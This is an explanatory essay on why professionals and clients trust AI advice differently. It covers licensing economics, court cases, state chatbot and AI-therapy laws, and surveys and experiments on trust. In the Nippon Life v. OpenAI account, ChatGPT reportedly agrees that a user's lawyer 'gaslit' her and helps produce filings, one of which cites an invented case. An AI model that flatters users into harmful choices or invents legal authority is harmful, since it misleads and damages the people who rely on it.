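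Defenders of licensing argue that an exclusive right to give advice also protects buyers who can't judge its quality. Suppose 100 people need advice that is worth $1,000 from a competent adviser and nothing from an incompetent one. Without licensing, half the advisers are competent, nobody can tell which, and advice costs $200. Buyers gain $300 each on average, or $30,000 in all. With licensing, every adviser is competent, but advice costs $600. If 20 people can no longer afford it, the other 80 gain $400 each, or $32,000 in all, so buyers as a group are slightly better off and advisers earn more. If 30 people drop out, buyers gain only $28,000, which is less than they would gain without licensing.

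The case for an exclusive right to give advice weakens as unlicensed advice improves. If 80% of the unlicensed advisers were competent, buyers would gain $60,000 without licensing. Chatbots are improving every few months, so an unchanged law that once helped buyers could start to hurt them.

If professions are protecting themselves from AI, we should expect professional bodies to issue warnings when a chatbot threatens their members' work, and legislators then to restrict who may do that work. Concern for clients could produce the same sequence, so details such as whether anyone had evidence of harm, who lobbied, and whether the rule allows competent unlicensed advisers are better evidence of the motive.

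### Legal advice without a lawyer

Many American states once let almost anyone practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the right to every voter. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces how that changed. Early limits applied to unlicensed people who represented others in court. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the limit protected litigants from "pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to compete with lawyers for legal work outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services. The ban followed the competition, as Abbott's theory would predict, but that doesn't show whether the corporations gave good advice.

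The most informative recent case concerns legal advice given by people, not AI. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train people who are not lawyers, including a pastor, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debt. New York reserves such advice for lawyers, and Upsolve argued that this violates its right to free speech. A judge first sided with Upsolve. In September 2025 a federal appeals court overturned that decision and told the lower court to apply a less demanding test, under which a rule must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary (Second Circuit, 2025).

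Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test on 6 March 2026 and upheld New York's rule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his opinion. Upsolve had promised that its advice would be reliable, but Kaplan called this "beside the point" because a state may judge a licensing rule by its general effects. He decided the case without outside evidence of harm or quality, so New York didn't have to show that Upsolve's volunteers would hurt anyone, and Upsolve had no chance to show that they would help.

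Kaplan also noted that Upsolve is free to publish its training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defence. But it may not apply the guide to one person's case. A chatbot gives that kind of individual advice when a user describes their lawsuit and asks which defence to choose, so a court that followed Kaplan's reasoning could treat the chatbot like the pastor if it first decided that the ban covers software.

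Lawyers' incomes don't neatly explain which groups took which side in *Upsolve v. James*. According to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*, legal-aid, consumer and civil rights groups backed the state, while the NAACP, the National Center for Access to Justice and libertarian groups backed Upsolve. Legal-aid lawyers serve people who can't pay, so free advice from a pastor would take little income from them, and they seem more likely to be motivated by fear for their clients. Critics still suspect protectionism, and a March 2026 Supreme Court brief in the case cites both Stigler and Kleiner.

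An insurance company brought the first major test involving a chatbot. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later to reopen it. He told her that she had signed away the right. She then gave their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, so she fired her lawyers and used it to keep pursuing the case. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, followed by a new lawsuit. Kalish counts more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case.

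Nippon wants OpenAI to pay for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", and denies that it has the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

If Nippon's account is true, it suffered real losses as Dela Torre's opponent, but licensing laws exist mainly to protect clients. Dela Torre was probably harmed too, since she gave up her lawyers to pursue a claim that her lawyer had correctly told her was closed, though this is also Nippon's version and no court has ruled on it. Lawyers would gain from a ruling against OpenAI, even though Nippon sued for its own reasons. Rules can therefore protect a profession's income without the profession asking for it.

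### New York's chatbot bill

In April 2025, New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a bill to make companies that run chatbots liable for professional advice. According to *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, the original version covers any "substantive" response that would be unlicensed practice of law, medicine or another licensed profession if a person gave it. Users could sue for their actual damages, and companies could not avoid liability by warning them that they were talking to a machine.

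The bill's history resembles what we would expect if professionals were protecting their status. The American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, *The New York Times* reported the warning, and the sponsors quoted the report in their memo supporting the bill. But the psychologists' stated worry was for patients, because chatbots that agree with everything could lead vulnerable people to hurt themselves or others.

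Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presents the bill as a measure against impersonation. She says people could still get general advice from a chatbot as long as it doesn't present itself as a licensed professional. The bill's original wording seems to go further. Upsolve's volunteers planned to call themselves "Justice Advocates", so nobody would have mistaken them for lawyers, but their advice still broke New York's rules. A chatbot that openly calls itself a chatbot could be in the same position.

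The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI, speaking only for itself, supported the bill. In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), it argued that unregulated chatbots can mislead and harm the public, but gave no figures. It also thought the bill covered too much, including interior design, and wanted legislators to start where health, safety or constitutional rights are most at risk. Legal advice would probably still be among the first areas covered, so lawyers would lose little if the bill were narrowed this way.

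The same committee prepared the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's governing body approved on 31 October. Under the guidelines, lawyers may use AI but have a duty to check its work. The association therefore accepts AI that works under lawyers, while its committee wants limits on AI that works without them. A professional who sincerely believed that clients can't catch errors would want the same division, so it fits both explanations.

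Businesses that lobbied against the bill also had money at stake. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents more than 1,200 companies, warned in its *Memorandum in Opposition* (2026) that the bill could stop a chatbot from explaining a lab result or summarising a clause in a lease. CTA also complained that people could sue without showing actual harm, which seems to conflict with Perkins Coie's reading that they could recover only actual damages. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, also opposed the bill, though its *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) endorses the aim of stopping AI from fraudulently posing as a professional.

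The bill reached the Senate floor in March but never passed. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). So the backing of a lawyers' committee was not enough against the technology industry, at least this year. Jeong (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reports that Japan, by contrast, plans to loosen the rules that reserve work for lawyers and tax accountants so that those rules don't hold back AI services.

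### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois went further than New York by banning AI therapy in August 2025, and officials there said openly that they wanted to protect jobs. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing regulator, IDFPR, says the law will protect patients from unqualified AI products "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers.

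The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, lobbied for the law, which passed unanimously. NASW-Illinois' *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806* (2025) celebrates the law as protecting clients, especially children. It also invites social workers to join because their membership helps the chapter push for laws that protect the profession. In a release from IDFPR (2025), Kyle Hillman, the chapter's legislative director, called the law a win for "public protection and professional integrity."

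Legislators offered reasons but no measurements. In Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Hernandez says that fake therapists, including chatbots, are "undoubtedly hurting countless people". Representative Syed told the Illinois House Democrats that companies were cutting costs by handing patients to unlicensed or non-human providers. Cheaper care from a worse provider harms patients who could have had a therapist, but it may help those who would otherwise have had no care.

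The Illinois *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* supports both readings. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It also limits licensed therapists, who can't let AI talk to clients therapeutically, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions, and who must review any treatment plan it drafts. These limits protect the income of the profession as a whole, even though they seem to go against therapists' own interests. A therapist who let AI handle routine sessions could treat more people, but she would take clients from other therapists by doing so.

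The ban exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim may therefore be legal too, even when a user tells it about suicidal thoughts. The ban clearly covers products sold as therapy, which compete most directly with therapists. Legislators who cared mainly about harm might worry at least as much about the chatbots that people already have on their phones, but someone who buys a product labelled as therapy is more likely to rely on it.

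The Act also gives AI developers no way to offer a product without a therapist, even if they can prove that it is safe. This is the strongest sign that Illinois was protecting therapists as well as patients, because patients' safety does not require reserving therapy for therapists when a product has been proven safe. However, legislators may have thought that no current product would qualify, and a law can be changed later.

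States can also act against harmful advice without reserving advice-giving for a profession. At least eight have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, and Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. A win for those states would punish bad advice without restricting good advice, but only after the damage was done. A licensing rule prevents the damage but also blocks much useful advice.

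### Financial advice that firms automate themselves

The financial industry has lobbied against limits on its software. Robo-advisers, programs that choose and manage investments based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire, have operated in the United States for more than a decade. The firms that run them register with the Securities and Exchange Commission like other investment advisers, so no rule reserves the work for humans.

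In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from software that predicts or guides what investors do. It feared that firms would use such software to steer customers into choices that profited the firm. Its argument relied more on what the technology could do than on losses customers had already suffered. Trade associations for brokers and fund managers objected that the proposal was far too broad, while the investor advocates at Better Markets supported stronger rules. The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

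A profession motivated mainly by caution about AI errors would probably have welcomed at least some new rules. The financial firms' behaviour is more consistent with protecting their income. Automation adds to a brokerage firm's profits because the firm owns the program, whereas a company whose chatbot gives therapy takes clients from therapists. Human advisers at brokerage firms may feel differently, since the firm could keep the program and lay them off, but the trade associations represent their employers.

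### What colleagues and clients think of professionals who use AI

Even a professional with no interest in lobbying has a reputation to protect. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 276 practising clinicians read about a doctor and rated the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. A doctor who didn't use generative AI scored 5.93, one who used it to verify a decision scored 4.99, and one who relied on it as the main tool scored 3.79. The same clinicians agreed that generative AI can help with accuracy. A doctor can therefore expect colleagues to think less of her for using a tool they consider useful, though she can reduce this effect by using it only as a check.

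The public reacts similarly, though less strongly. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a doctor, some versions of which mentioned AI. Participants rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Ratings were lower even for doctors who used AI only for administration, the use that patients in other surveys mind least. The differences were small, and people choosing a real doctor would also know her location, price and reviews.

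Another risk is that AI exposes a professional's mistakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. In half the versions, the adviser missed an invalid course choice. Later, either the adviser corrected the mistake alone, the adviser asked an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation pointed it out. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

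The adviser's errors reduced participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again. Trust in the AI didn't change significantly, even when the AI had caught the error. This is partly because the AI in the experiment was always right and never gave its reasons, which left participants little to judge it by. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects.

Clients who buy a credence good often don't notice their adviser's mistakes. When an AI corrects the adviser in front of them, they see the mistake and trust the adviser less, even though they got the right answer. This gives professionals a selfish reason to hide AI checks from clients, but not to avoid the checks altogether. In these experiments, the adviser's error reduced trust at least as much when no AI was involved.

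In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot, then combined the results with the earlier data. Errors reduced trust in the technician, much as they had with the adviser. How AI came to be used in the scan also mattered. The table shows how much expertise participants thought the professional had, averaged across the versions with and without errors.

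| Professional | Works without AI | AI monitors automatically | Professional asks AI for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic adviser | 5.87 | 5.73 | 5.67 |
| Ultrasound technician | 4.61 | 5.71 | 4.99 |

Automatic monitoring raised the technician's rating by 1.1 points. Asking the AI for help made no reliable difference, and none of the differences for the academic adviser were reliable. In comments, a few participants took the technician's request for help as a sign of inexperience, while others found it conscientious. Patients may see automatic monitoring as part of a well-run clinic, whereas asking the AI is the individual's choice.

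Unlike Yang's and Reis's results, these show no clear penalty for the technician who used AI. The participants watched a scan and saw that it ended well, whereas people who read a short description know only that the doctor uses AI. A technician who uses AI to check image quality also hands over less of the job than a doctor who lets AI choose the treatment. The penalty probably depends on whether AI seems to replace the skill the client is paying for. If so, a hospital that installs automatic checks for everybody could spare its doctors much of the embarrassment.

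### Income, identity and the loss of skill

Surveys that ask professionals whether they fear AI often combine three worries. Suppose a hospital promises a radiologist her full salary for life while AI reads the routine scans. If she stops objecting, she was worried about income. If she still objects because reading scans is what makes her a radiologist, she is worried about her professional identity. If she accepts but asks to keep reading some scans without AI, she is worried about losing her skill.

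Fear of replacement is about both income and identity. *An international survey on AI in radiology* (Huisman and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,041 radiologists and trainees, mostly in Europe, and more than a third feared that AI would replace them. Those with a basic knowledge of AI were more likely to be afraid, while those with intermediate or advanced knowledge were less likely. Learning more may have reassured them, or less anxious radiologists may have chosen to study AI. The answers date from 2019, when the software was much weaker, so today's experts have less reason to feel safe.

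More recent evidence suggests that many professionals are impatient for AI to do more. *2026 Future of Professionals* (Runyon, 2026) summarises a Thomson Reuters survey of more than 1,800 people in law, tax, accounting and related work. Almost 30% of those in mid-career said they would change jobs within two years if AI failed to deliver the value they expected. Workers who mainly feared replacement would be unlikely to leave an employer for being too slow with AI. Many may hope that AI will raise their own output and income, and expect job losses to happen elsewhere.

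Nearly half of the same group worried about AI's effect on independent judgement and on learning through experience, and lawyers expected that junior colleagues could need almost two more years to develop judgement that others can trust. Most doctors in the American Medical Association's survey also worried about losing skills, yet most of them use AI, so this worry alone doesn't stop people from using it.

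Some evidence supports the worry. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, followed experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared different patients before and after and didn't assign the AI at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

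Losing skill harms clients as well as professionals. If years of relying on AI cut the catch rate of the professional in the earlier example from 80% to 50%, she would act on 25 of the AI's 50 errors instead of 10. So a doctor who asks to do some colonoscopies without AI may be looking after her patients, even if the request also protects her position.

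## What clients would do without AI

Clients may also rely on AI more than professionals do simply because their alternatives are worse.

### When the less accurate adviser is the better choice

Suppose a tenant can ask a free AI that is right 85% of the time or pay $400 for a lawyer who is right 95% of the time. If a wrong answer is worth nothing to him, the lawyer's extra accuracy is worth 10% of the value of a right answer. He therefore does better with the AI when a right answer is worth less than $4,000. In a dispute over a $1,500 deposit, the lawyer's extra accuracy would be worth $150.

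The table shows what each choice gives him on average, if his own guess is right half the time.

| Value of a right answer | His own guess | The AI | The lawyer, after her fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $750 | $1,275 | $1,025 |
| $4,000 | $2,000 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $17,000 | $18,600 |

The tenant trusts the AI less than he trusts the lawyer in every row, but he should still rely on it for the deposit. He should hire the lawyer for the $20,000 question. If he can't raise $400, using the AI is still worth $7,000 more to him than guessing. The lawyer can agree with every figure and still think the AI isn't good enough, because she compares it with her own 95%.

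Waiting can make a doctor's answer worth less to a client than an AI's, even when the doctor is more accurate. Suppose a doctor charges nothing and is right 95% of the time, but waiting for an appointment takes 15% off the value of a right answer. If an immediate right answer is worth V, her answer is worth about 0.81V on average. A free, immediate answer from an AI that is right 85% of the time is worth 0.85V, so the AI does better however much is at stake.

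The example leaves out the harm that wrong answers do. If a wrong answer harms the tenant as much as a right one helps him, the AI is a better choice than the lawyer only for questions worth less than $2,000. Harm can also make the AI's advice worse than none. If doing nothing does no harm, the advice is worth taking unless a wrong answer does more than about 5.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Advice about a cold easily meets this condition, but advice to ignore chest pain may not.

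The example also assumes that the tenant uses the same adviser for every question. If he could tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, he would take only those 15% to the lawyer. He would pay her an average of $60 across all his questions and be right about 99% of the time, assuming she is as accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong as on the rest. That would beat using the AI alone for any question worth more than about $420. If he can't tell, and picks 15% of his questions at random, the lawyer is worth paying only for questions worth more than $4,000, as before. Members of the public did badly at spotting wrong medical answers, so most clients are probably closer to the second case.

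The client may not know what is at stake, either. If he thinks he is arguing about a deposit when he is about to lose a $20,000 claim, using the AI costs him $1,600 on average.

The $400 also buys a right to complain. If a wrong answer from the lawyer led to compensation worth half of V on average, the limit would fall from $4,000 to $3,200. Many clients don't realise they give up this right when they use AI instead. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a survey of 5,026 consumers in April 2026. Its *AI Consumer Research* reports that only 40% knew they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad investment advice. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 39% knew this, and 41% wrongly believed they could complain to the firm or to an ombudsman.

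### Why people ask chatbots about their health

The West Health-Gallup survey of 5,660 American adults in late 2025 found that many people relied on AI without trusting it much. Among those who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither, according to Raynes and Maese. Few trusted it strongly, and 11% had received advice they thought was unsafe. Even so, 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of the AI's answers.

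Poorer users were more likely to have turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit. This was true of 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 a year, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

Overall, though, users cited speed more often than cost. In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 71% of recent users wanted answers quickly and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours. Some had felt dismissed by a provider in the past (21%) or were too embarrassed to talk to a person (18%). Even a well-insured patient can therefore have only a poor alternative to AI when offices are closed or the subject is embarrassing.

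84% of recent users still saw a doctor, so most hadn't replaced theirs with AI. The survey's projection that 14 million adults skipped a visit looks too high. West Health says about 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

In the June 2026 survey that found most Americans uncomfortable with AI in their own care, Pew also asked why people use chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults do so for at least one of eight reasons, including 28% who wanted information quickly, 25% who wanted to work out the cause of symptoms, and 22%, or about two-thirds of the users, who wanted information at little or no cost. Fifteen per cent of adults used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, so an error could keep them from seeing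 anyone who would catch it.

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 28% of lower-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 48% of upper-income adults. We would expect the opposite if a lack of alternatives were the main reason to use chatbots. Chatbot use in general follows the same pattern, so some poorer people may not use chatbots for anything. However, Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) found that uninsured Americans were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age, income and other factors. Poor alternatives therefore seem to push some people towards AI, but familiarity with the technology probably matters more.

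The same Pew report suggests that people knowingly accept less accuracy from chatbots. Of those who got health information from chatbots, 48% called it highly convenient and only 18% called it highly accurate. Of those who got it from doctors and other providers, 65% called it highly accurate.

### Unmet need for legal help

For many people with a legal problem, the realistic alternative to AI is no advice. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) funds free civil legal help for Americans on low incomes. In 2026 a family of four qualifies if it earns no more than $41,250. LSC reports that the organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, which is close to two million applicants according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

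*The Justice Gap Report* (2022), from the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. LSC still treats this figure, from a survey of about 5,000 adults, as the most recent. It predates the spread of chatbots, so it shows fairly directly what people did without them. Among those who didn't seek help for a problem, 46% gave cost as a reason, and 53% of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. LSC uses these numbers to ask Congress for $2.1 billion, so it has a reason to define need broadly. But even if the true share were half as large, the alternative to AI would often be little or no legal help.

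People who are not poor also have unmet legal needs. In a 2023 survey of 17,688 people in England and Wales, two-thirds had faced at least one legal issue in the previous four years. Almost a third of them, or more than 22% of the population, did not get it adequately resolved, according to New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024).

Some of these people now ask a chatbot. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK in the winter of 2025–26. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 (16.3%) of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot for help with it. Many asked about housing, employment, debt or family law, which British legal aid mostly doesn't cover, according to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning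 to AI* (2026).

Some chatbot users had other options. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that chatbot users were more likely than others to be employed and to seek further help from an advice charity. As with health, some people use AI before going to a human adviser. The sample came from Prolific, whose members are used to doing things online, so probably fewer than one in six British people with a dispute ask a chatbot.

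Richard Orpin heads the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. In the board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, he says AI could be "genuinely transformative" for people who can't afford advice. A lawyer who sees only the questions that chatbots get wrong may find this naive, because people who got a good answer from one have no reason to come to her.

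### Unmet need for financial advice

Few people take professional financial advice, but it is less clear how many need it. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) of 17,950 British adults, 8.6% had received regulated advice on investments, pensions or retirement in the previous 12 months. Another 29%, equivalent to 15.8 million people, had received none but might need support, because they had at least £10,000 to invest or would soon draw on a pension of that size.

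Sixty per cent of these people said they had no need of an adviser, and only 14%, which would be about 2.2 million people, mentioned fees. Those who saw no need may be wrong, since buyers of a credence good can't easily judge what they are missing. The FCA's measure also leaves out most people with little money. In the same survey, 29% of adults who disclosed their assets had less than £1,000 to invest, and some of them may need advice about debt more than the savers need advice about shares.

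Price affects what people would consider, and they seemed to like free help more than automation. The FCA asked the unadvised group to imagine inheriting £100,000 to invest. Thirty-six per cent would consider paying £1,500 for one-off advice from a local adviser, 76% would consider a free website that explained their options, and only 19% would consider paying £500 a year for an automated service that recommended an investment.

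The tenant's example suggests that clients should use AI for small questions and pay for help with large ones, but Britons do something closer to the opposite. About 17% of those who had shopped for or used a financial product used AI to help, but the share was around a third for pensions and investments and nearly half for debt advice, though that last figure is rough because few respondents had sought debt advice. The example can partly explain this, because the more advice costs, the larger the questions for which AI is the better choice. With the same accuracies, a £1,500 fee is worth paying only if a right answer is worth more than £15,000. On an inheritance of £100,000, the difference between a sensible investment and a mediocre one may well be less than that.

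Charities in Britain give free debt advice, so embarrassment may be a bigger reason than cost for people to ask AI about debt. In the FCA's 2026 survey, 31% of AI users agreed that AI would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person.

Between 62% and 80% of people who used AI to choose financial products, depending on the product, compared its advice with other information, and a quarter or fewer followed its suggestion. People who use AI for health information may be less careful. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident that they can tell true from false, and few take steps to check.

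### Why surveys of users overstate clients' trust

People who use AI for health advice trust it far more than people who don't. In KFF's survey of 1,343 American adults in early 2026, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. Since 29% of adults were users, these figures imply that about a third of all adults trusted it. A researcher who surveyed only users would report more than twice that share.

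Other surveys show the same gap. In Angus Reid Forum's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc*, only 14% of Americans used AI for health and wellness, but 88% of them trusted it in healthcare, compared with 38% of everyone else. In the FCA's 2026 survey, 57% of people who used AI for their finances thought it gave reliable financial information or advice, compared with 26% of all consumers.

People can start using AI because they trust it, or come to trust it through use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. People who got a bad answer may also have stopped using chatbots, so surveys of current users would miss them. Each survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show how much each process contributes.

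Even among users, KFF's 69% is about double the 33% in the West Health-Gallup survey. This is probably partly because Gallup, like the endoscopy survey, offered a neutral answer.

The choice of sample can reverse a comparison between professionals and clients. Suppose that among both doctors and patients, 69% of people who use AI trust it and 18% of those who don't use it do. If 72% of doctors use AI, as the American Medical Association found, and 29% of patients do, then 55% of all doctors trust it, 22 points more than the 33% of all patients who do. But a researcher who surveyed only patients who use AI would compare 55% of doctors with 69% of patients and conclude that doctors trust AI less.

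## How to tell the explanations apart

Better samples would show how large the difference between professionals and clients is, but not what causes it. Asking professionals why they avoid AI, or why they want their clients to avoid it, may not reveal the cause either, because some of the possible answers sound much better than others.

### Why professionals' stated reasons can't settle it

A doctor sounds responsible if she says that AI could hurt her patients or that they might sue her over its mistakes, but selfish if she says that it would cost her income. Suppose 100 doctors don't want patients to use chatbots to interpret scans, 60 because patients can't spot the errors and 40 because doctors would lose work. If 30 of those 40 tell a pollster they are worried about safety, the survey will show 90 worried about safety and 10 about income.

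Pollsters can use a list experiment to make it less embarrassing for doctors to admit that they avoid AI to protect their income. Half the doctors see four ordinary reasons for avoiding AI and say how many apply to them, but not which. The other half see the same four plus "it would cost me income". If the first half average 2.1 reasons and the second half 2.4, lost income is a reason for about 30% of doctors.

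A list experiment doesn't help if people are wrong about their own attitudes. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people took part in experiments with investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, yet most of those who could choose their adviser picked the professional. The participants were clients, but professionals may be no better at predicting their own behaviour.

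Answers also depend on what the interviewer asks about. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), which deals with AI and the law, all ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. The interviews in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* covered AI more broadly, and only three of 20 health professionals worried about the legal consequences of rejecting its advice. Two others thought AI could help them legally by documenting the reasons for a decision. Even the ten physicians' answer doesn't tell us whether they were worried about safety or liability, since relying on AI uncritically puts patients at risk of harm and doctors at risk of legal trouble.

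One of the 20, a GP, said he would feel comfortable only if the technology company took on the liability. Researchers could check this by making him that offer and seeing whether he then uses the AI.

### What each explanation predicts

For each explanation, the table shows how five changes should affect the difference in trust between professionals and clients if that explanation alone were true. Four of the changes affect professionals or the advice they see. The last affects clients, because no change to professionals would improve clients' alternatives.

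| Change | Knowledge of AI errors | Liability | Status protection | Clients' outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sue or sanction the professional | No change | Professionals rely on AI about as much as clients do | No change | No change |
| Nobody knows who wrote the advice | Professionals still mark down wrong answers | No change in ratings of quality | Professionals stop marking down AI's answers | No change |
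| Professionals see how often the AI is right | Reliance rises or falls to match its accuracy | Little change | Little change, or more resistance if the AI does well | No change |
| The task earns the profession no money | No change | No change | Less resistance | No change |
| Clients can see a professional quickly and for free | No change | No change | No change | Clients rely on AI less |

Real results would be messier. Mock jurors often judged doctors more harshly for overruling AI, so removing liability could make some doctors rely on it less. It could also make the AI less accurate. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they fear lawsuits. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the company then has a stronger incentive to make its AI accurate.

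Hiding the source has a different problem. Suppose a doctor can't check an answer herself and believes that specialists are right 90% of the time and AI 80%. She should trust the answer less if she learns that an AI wrote it, even if she doesn't care about protecting her status. An experimenter can deal with this by first showing her that the AI and the specialists were right equally often. If she believes the figures and still trusts the AI's answer less, her estimate of its accuracy can't be the reason.

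### Law professors who didn't know which answers were AI's

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Julian Nyarko at Stanford, is the largest blind comparison by legal experts. The team invited all 60 American professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. The professors wrote questions of the kind first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions written by others, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each and doing no research. Two Google AI products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 at a similar length.

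The professors then compared nearly 3,000 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. All 16 chose the AI's answer more often than not, and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. Professors whose own answers had done well were no more likely than the others to prefer a human answer, so the stronger teachers don't seem to have noticed flaws in the AI's answers that the weaker ones missed.

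Professors could also flag an answer as "Low Quality: Harms student learning", and they flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers and 12% of their colleagues'. The label covered anything likely to mislead or confuse a student, and the rate for individual professors' answers ranged from 1% to almost 40%. ABA Journal called the flagged answers "pedagogically harmful", which is accurate but easy to misread, because an answer that teaches the rule clearly could still lose a client's case if it ignored one awkward fact. The radiation oncologists in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* marked whether an answer could do harm if a doctor used it in a clinical decision, which is much closer to the risk practising professionals worry about.

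The law study made three of the table's changes at once. Nobody could sue the professors over an answer, they didn't know its source, and answering a student's question earns them no extra fee. So we can't tell from their preference for AI which of liability, status or income would have mattered in a law office. Their preference does count against the idea that legal knowledge alone turns experts against AI's answers, at least for short questions about contract law. But the professors who volunteered may have been more open to AI than the 44 who didn't, and they had only three minutes to write the answers that the AI beat.

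People write better answers when they have time. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five doctors at an Israeli hospital submitted real clinical problems and rated the answers blind. Human researchers who had searched the medical literature scored higher than the AI models for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall scores did not reliably differ.

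### What changes when professionals see the source

Ben Shitrit and colleagues also had the same doctors rate AI answers they knew came from AI. The median rating was 4 out of 5 whether or not the doctors knew. But there were only five doctors, they asked different questions in each stage, and they wrote their own prompts only when they knew they were using AI, so a moderate bias against AI could have gone unnoticed.

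*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) better isolates the effect of believing that advice comes from an AI. The participants, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, received eight chest X-rays with written advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, and this drop was about half as large as the drop for wrong advice. The label made no reliable difference to the other doctors' ratings.

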